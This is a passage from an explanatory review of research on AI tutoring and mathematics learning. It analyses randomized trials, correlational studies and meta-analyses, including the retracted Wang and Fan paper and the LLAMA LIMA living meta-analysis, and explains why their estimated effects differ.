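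However, only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those users had just one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that so large an effect from so little use isn't believable. If the assistant affected only its users, an average loss of 0.29 SD would mean that each user lost

0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD.

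That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%, which one or two sessions with a chatbot are very unlikely to do.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have replaced other learning activities. Users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions. But that explanation can't account for a loss among students who never opened the assistant. Instructors might have changed their teaching after adding it, for example by posting fewer online activities, which would affect every student. The losses could also come partly from chance differences between instructors. Final grades reflect each instructor's standards as well as what students know, so with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could noticeably lower an average.

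The trial also provides little evidence about AI tutoring. By default, the assistant answered questions directly, and only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode on. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on a wider release.

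### Goblins and the limits of a correlation

A study of Goblins, a mathematics practice site with an AI tutor, found much higher use. It followed 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and the tutor helped students by text, voice or drawing on a shared whiteboard. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of the students solved at least two problems a week. These students scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

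Nobody assigned the students at random to use Goblins more or less, so the tutor may not have caused this difference. Motivation could produce all of it. Suppose that motivated students score 0.22 SD higher than others whether or not they use Goblins, and that they make up 75% of the regular users but only 25% of everyone else. The gap between the two groups would then be

(0.75 − 0.25) × 0.22 = 0.11 SD,

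even if Goblins taught nobody anything. Researchers can compare students with similar earlier scores, but two students with the same score may still differ in motivation.

The study could also have underestimated the effect of Goblins, because some teachers assigned the tutor mainly to students who were struggling. The nonprofit that commissioned the study hopes to run a randomized trial.

The study is more informative about how much students used Goblins than about how much they learned. Jing Liu, one of its researchers, who also led the Maryland trial, suspects that students liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Teachers' control over the assignments may also have encouraged use. But two problems a week is a low threshold, and only 6% of students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

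### Why the results differ

The randomized trials differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Trial | Comparison group | Time with the tool | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Practice without technology | Four 90-minute sessions | Topics just practiced | −17% |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Practice without technology | Four 90-minute sessions | Topics just practiced | No clear difference |
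| Harvard | Active-learning class | One lesson | Lesson just finished | +0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| Tennessee, second year | Usual remedial sessions | 10.8 hours of practice, little of it with the AI | General mathematics | +0.08 SD |
| Sierra Leone | Normal lessons | About 15 hours | Recent and earlier material | +0.26 SD |
| England, physics | Self-directed revision | About 2 hours assigned | One topic | +0.31 SD |
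| Maryland | Courses without the assistant | 85% of students never used it | Final grades | −0.37 SD |

A tutor should look better when the alternative is weak. This may have raised Gemini's measured effect in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, and lowered Khanmigo's, since many of the comparison students also had practice software. But the comparison group can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain came from Harvard, where the alternative was a well-designed class. No trial compared the same tutor with both a strong and a weak alternative.

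The type of test may matter as much. The Harvard and English tests each covered a single lesson or topic, while the Tennessee test covered a wide range of mathematics. The results fit the pattern of larger effects on narrower tests, but this explanation is also conjecture, because none of the trials gave its students both kinds of test and compared the results.

Teacher involvement is a popular explanation for the success in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI consider the teachers as essential as Gemini, but the trial had no group that used Gemini without teacher-led lessons. In Tennessee, a teacher or specialist also led the sessions, and most students still ignored the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low did test one form of human support in their study of the reading tutor. They report that assigning human tutors to encourage the children increased use of the reading tutor but did not raise achievement.

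The amount of use may not explain the difference between Tennessee and Sierra Leone. Students in Sierra Leone spent more time with the AI, but the numbers of messages were closer than one would expect from the descriptions. In the second year, students still in the Tennessee sessions averaged 2.7 chats a week with about four messages per chat, or about 11 messages a week. If students wrote half of the 113,344 messages in Sierra Leone, each pair wrote about 15 a week. Use in Tennessee was very uneven, though, and about half of the students who practiced in a typical week opened no chats.

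More hours of study don't seem to explain the whole difference either. At the Tennessee rate of about 0.008 SD per hour, 15 hours would produce a gain of about 0.12 SD, less than half the Gemini classes' gain. This comparison is rough because an hour of study may raise scores more on a test that covers recent lessons. Neither trial randomly assigned students to different amounts of use, so their estimates of gain per hour assume that access to the program helped only through the time students spent on it.

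Differences in total study time matter less in the Tennessee, Sierra Leone and Harvard trials than in some others, such as Asher and colleagues' experiment, where Socratic tutoring took almost twice as long as reading explanations. In Tennessee, attendance was the same in both groups. In Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced normal lessons, and the Harvard students learned more in less time.

Trials have come closer to testing the effect of giving students answers than that of any other tutor feature. The Turkish students did worse with a chatbot that gave answers than with one that gave hints, but the chatbot that gave hints had also been supplied with correct solutions, which may explain some of the difference. In Maryland, instructors chose whether the assistant answered directly or tutored, and too few chose tutoring for a useful comparison.

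Limiting access to help doesn't always improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to study with only a textbook, with an AI tutor available after they had first read on their own, or with the tutor available throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first, although Fischer and colleagues had worried that early access might do harm. This is compatible with the Turkish result, because asking about a text is different from having a chatbot solve the practice problems.

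### The effect of errors

None of these trials isolates the effect of a tutor's errors on learning. The Turkish trial shows what is missing:

| | Without supplied solutions | With correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives answers | GPT Base | Not tested |
| Chatbot gives hints | Not tested | GPT Tutor |

Testing a chatbot that gave correct answers would show how much of the harm remained without the errors. The harm might be smaller because students would no longer copy wrong methods, or larger because a chatbot that is usually right gives them less reason to think for themselves. This case matters most today because leading models now seldom get school mathematics wrong. An open chatbot in late 2026 is closer to the untested one in the top row than to GPT Base.

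The Tennessee and Sierra Leone researchers sorted messages by type, such as hints or direct solutions, but did not measure how often the AI was wrong. Even if they had, students who met more errors would probably have been working on harder problems, so comparing them with other students would raise the same difficulty as in the Goblins study.

A direct test would randomly assign students to two versions of a tutor that differed only in how often they were wrong. Suppose that, at a realistic error rate, errors lower the average test score by a third of a point out of 100, as in the earlier example of an error that affects one problem in 100, and that scores have an SD of 20 points. The effect would be about 0.017 SD, and a trial would need more than 50,000 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Researchers could use far fewer students by planting errors, as Li and colleagues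 did in statistics, and giving an unassisted test weeks later. They would also have to correct any false ideas the students had picked up.

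## Pooled estimates of the effect on mathematics learning

A single trial often leaves a wide range of possible effects, so researchers combine trials in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of the results of many studies. More precise studies, which are usually the larger ones, count for more. Because the studies use different tests, researchers first convert each result into a common unit, often Hedges' g:

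g = J × (average gain with AI − average gain without AI) / SD, where J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9).

N is the number of students in the study. J corrects for a slight tendency of small studies to overestimate effects in SD. For 40 students, J is 0.98, so g is nearly the same as the effects in SD given for individual trials.

The choice of standard deviation (SD) can matter more than the correction. If nearly everyone scored low before the lessons, the first test might have an SD of 10 points and the final test an SD of 20. Dividing by the first SD would then give an effect twice as large as dividing by the second.

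### The LLAMA LIMA estimate

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a living meta-analysis of generative AI's effect on mathematics learning, updated every two months. Version 6, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and gives an average effect of g = 0.52 (95% credible interval 0.32 to 0.72). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with AI would do better than about 70% of students without it.

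To qualify, a study had to compare the mathematics performance of people who learned with generative AI and people who learned without it. It also had to be in English and either peer-reviewed or a preprint under review. When a study contained implausible statistics or references that didn't exist, the researchers wrote to its authors and left it out if nobody replied. The list includes the Turkish trial but not the Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials, perhaps because the rules exclude reports outside peer review.

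In nine of the 37 studies, teachers or researchers used the AI themselves for at least part of the intervention, for example to write lesson plans, so not all the studies tested a tutor. The average effect in the 25 studies in which students conversed with an AI was 0.54, so leaving out the other studies would hardly change the result.

The credible interval describes the uncertainty in the average effect, but effects vary far more between individual studies. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate that the true effects of different studies have a standard deviation of 0.42. If those effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −0.3 and 1.3, and about one study in nine has a negative true effect.

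The researchers therefore put more weight on what distinguishes the studies with large effects:

| Feature of the study | Studies | Estimated g |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplemented a teacher | 27 | 0.68 |
| No teacher in either group | 8 | 0.21 |
| AI replaced the teacher | 4 | 0.09 |
| Students worked in groups | 7 | 1.08 |
| Teacher led the whole class | 8 | 0.92 |
| Tutoring | 1 | 0.83 |
| Students worked individually | 32 | 0.41 |

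The evidence that the teacher's role matters is strong, since the data favor a model that includes it over one that doesn't by about 60 to 1. For how students were grouped, this ratio ranged from 3 to 84 depending on the starting assumptions. The figure for tutoring comes from one study.

Effects also grew with the total hours of the intervention, h. The estimate was 0.39 at one hour and rose by 0.14 with each doubling:

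g ≈ 0.39 + 0.14 log₂ h.

This formula fits the large school trials badly. It predicts effects of about 0.87 SD for the 10.8 hours of practice in Tennessee's second year and 0.94 SD for the 15 hours in Sierra Leone, but the measured effects were 0.08 and 0.26 SD. Most of the Tennessee practice didn't involve the AI, which could explain the gap there but not in Sierra Leone.

### Why the average exceeds the effects in large trials

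The larger studies in LLAMA LIMA also found smaller effects. Grouping its 37 studies by size and counting each study equally gives these averages:

| Participants | Studies | Share of all participants | Average g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 23 | 21% | 0.71 |
| 100 to 200 | 9 | 22% | 0.38 |
| Over 200 | 5 | 57% | 0.20 |

The largest study, with 1,628 participants, found an effect of 0.15. Large studies have less influence on the pooled estimate than one might expect, because a study's weight is roughly

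1 / (4/n + 0.42²),

where n is its number of participants and 0.42 is the SD of the true effects. A study of 1,600 people gets a weight of about 5.6 and a study of 50 gets 3.9, so 32 times as many participants earn only 1.4 times the weight. This is sensible if the studies measure different things, since even a huge study then shows only what happened in one setting. But if small studies tend to exaggerate, the average will too.

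Small studies can overstate effects because of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes more often than failures. With 50 participants, an effect has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 and only significant benefits were published, the published effects would average about 0.7.

Strohmaier and colleagues tested for publication bias and found weak evidence against it. Their analysis started from even odds that the bias was present and ended with a 27% probability. The corrected effect was 0.50, but its credible interval ran from 0.00 to 0.72 because the analysis still gave a 4% probability to no average effect. Four of the 23 smallest studies found negative effects, so failures do get published. Selective publication may account for some of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

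Study size also varied with the teacher's role. Seven of the eight studies without a teacher had more than 100 participants, compared with seven of the 25 in which AI only supplemented a teacher. Among those 25, the average effect was 0.78 in the smaller studies and 0.49 in the larger ones, so the gap between small and large studies shrinks but remains when a teacher is present. The researchers analyzed one feature at a time, and they warn that such comparisons can't show what caused the differences.

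They also examined several other explanations for the large average:

| Possible explanation | Result in LLAMA LIMA |
|---|---|
| Short interventions | Shorter ones had smaller effects |
| Lack of random assignment | Inconclusive: 0.35 with students assigned at random, 0.70 with whole classes assigned at random, 0.54 with neither |
| Testing straight after the lessons | Inconclusive: 0.51 for immediate tests, 0.72 for delayed ones |
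| Mixing different uses of AI | Inconclusive: 0.37 to 0.54, depending on the purpose |
| Small samples | Covered only indirectly, by the test for publication bias |
| Tests close to the practiced material | Not tested |

Short interventions don't seem to be the explanation, although long studies may differ from short ones in other ways. Immediate testing is harder to rule out, because only three of the 74 results came from delayed tests. The 12 studies that randomized individual students had a lower average effect than the rest, as one would expect if enthusiastic teachers volunteer their classes for the AI group. But the whole-class trials had the highest average of all, so the pattern isn't consistent.

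In the individual trials, narrower tests tended to go with larger effects, and this may matter when judging the size of the pooled estimate. An effect of 0.52 is similar to those in earlier meta-analyses of mathematics education cited by Strohmaier and colleagues, which found 0.55 for digital media and 0.50 for visualizations. But it would be very large among the 747 randomized trials in education cited by Contractor and Reyes, which used standardized tests and had a median effect of 0.10 SD. These benchmarks may differ for several reasons, but the broader tests used in the randomized trials are probably one of them. LLAMA LIMA would be more informative if it recorded how closely each test matched what students had practiced.

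### A retracted meta-analysis

A much larger estimate became widely known first. On May 6, 2025, the Nature Portfolio journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in which Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance (g = 0.867). The education researcher Ben Williamson told 404 Media that readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026).

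Six days after publication, František Bartoš, Patrícia Martinková and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers posted a reanalysis of the same data, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (2025). After correcting for publication bias, they found much smaller effects and no evidence of a benefit. Strohmaier and colleagues give the corrected estimate as 0.37. An estimate this far above zero can still be too uncertain to count as evidence of a benefit.

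Another critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, reported many errors in the numbers that Wang and Fan had taken from the original studies. Its authors asked the journal to consider a retraction after two weeks of correspondence had not resolved the dispute. These errors are a more basic problem than publication bias because no statistical correction can fix an average calculated from wrong numbers.

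The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, almost a year after publishing it. By then, hundreds of other papers had cited it. The editor said that "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" undermined confidence in its conclusions. Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal.

An early meta-analysis will include many hasty studies, because a careful study often takes more than a year to run and publish. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) argues that readers should have been suspicious of the paper from the start, because it appeared less than three years after ChatGPT's release, which was too soon for a meta-analysis. That goes too far, since researchers can average whatever studies exist, as LLAMA LIMA does every two months.

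Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* reports that Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the studies behind this meta-analysis and a similar one by Deng and colleagues. They found that most did not give the ChatGPT and control groups comparable teaching. As in the Sierra Leone trial, other differences between the lessons may therefore explain some of the gains.

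### O'Neill's audit and the mixing of different uses

Wang and Fan's paper is one of several flawed meta-analyses on AI in education. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana. All 39 meta-analyses report substantial benefits, but O'Neill examined 14 of them and found serious flaws in every one, including impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. Together the 14 have more than 3,000 citations.

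Some of the pooled studies could not have measured what AI adds. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another measured how anxious students felt after talking to a chatbot. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits, which would discourage researchers from submitting disappointing results.

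O'Neill's broader objection is that "AI" covers different treatments. A chatbot that solves homework and a tutor that asks questions may have opposite effects, so an average of the two would not describe either one. Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compares estimating a single average effect to asking whether mathematics education is effective.

Experiments support this objection and show that how students use an AI tool can matter as much as whether they have it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave all learners the same tool but randomly assigned some to be steered toward using it to learn, for example with written guidance or a requirement to take notes. In four of them, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

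LLAMA LIMA avoids the worst of these faults. It covers one subject, counts only mathematics performance and uses the control group whose activities were most like those of the AI group. The researchers also publish corrections. For version 6, they removed one study because they had misclassified its control group and another because its data came from a different team's paper without acknowledgment. They also added five new studies, and the average fell from 0.57 to 0.52. But O'Neill's objection still applies in part, because the 0.03 that LLAMA LIMA gives for the Turkish trial covers both the chatbot that gave answers away and the one that gave hints.

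### Stricter selections of studies

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a Stanford collection of more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the studies of student tools took place in American schools. AI usually improved students' work while they had it, but results were mixed once they worked without it.

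In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review. Of 868 newer papers, 201 used a suitable design, 97 passed a first screening by an LLM and 32 met the standard, which brought the total to 52. Five of the new studies of student tools took place in American schools. Using AI to understand material looked more promising than using it to produce work, but neither helped consistently, and there was still no evidence on whether gains last. Most of the new studies that measured academic outcomes did so in science or computer science, so the review provides less evidence about mathematics than LLAMA LIMA does.

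One of the new studies, by Rismanchian and colleagues, looked at a mathematics practice platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Afterward, students spent less time on practice problems written in text, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. On supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. Walker and colleagues think students may have let a chatbot do some of the practice. LLAMA LIMA can't detect this kind of loss because it averages the effects of lessons designed around AI.

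The Stanford team did not calculate an average effect. Susanna Loeb, a member of the team, told The Hechinger Report that it is still too early for a meta-analysis useful to schools (*An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education*, 2026).

Those who have tried with other selections get lower figures than LLAMA LIMA's:

| Source | What it averages | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| LLAMA LIMA | 37 studies in mathematics | 0.52 |
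| Contractor and Reyes | 24 estimates from 14 experiments on AI and learning | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.29) |
| Bartoš and colleagues | 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, corrected for publication bias | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| O'Neill, preliminary | 44 well-designed experiments | About zero |

Contractor and Reyes left their own experiment out of the average. They caution that many studies test specially designed tutors instead of ordinary chatbots, and that some compare AI with another good teaching method, which makes AI's effect look smaller. The third row comes from *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which covers older kinds of AI as well as LLMs. The correction there cut the average to about a third of its original size.

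None of the three lower figures is specific to mathematics, so AI could still help more in mathematics than in other subjects. But the five largest studies in LLAMA LIMA also average 0.20, which makes a typical effect of 0.52 in ordinary mathematics classes hard to believe. Even 0.2 is a poor prediction for any one tutor, because Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly range from −1.5 to 1.9, which includes every trial result from Maryland to Harvard.
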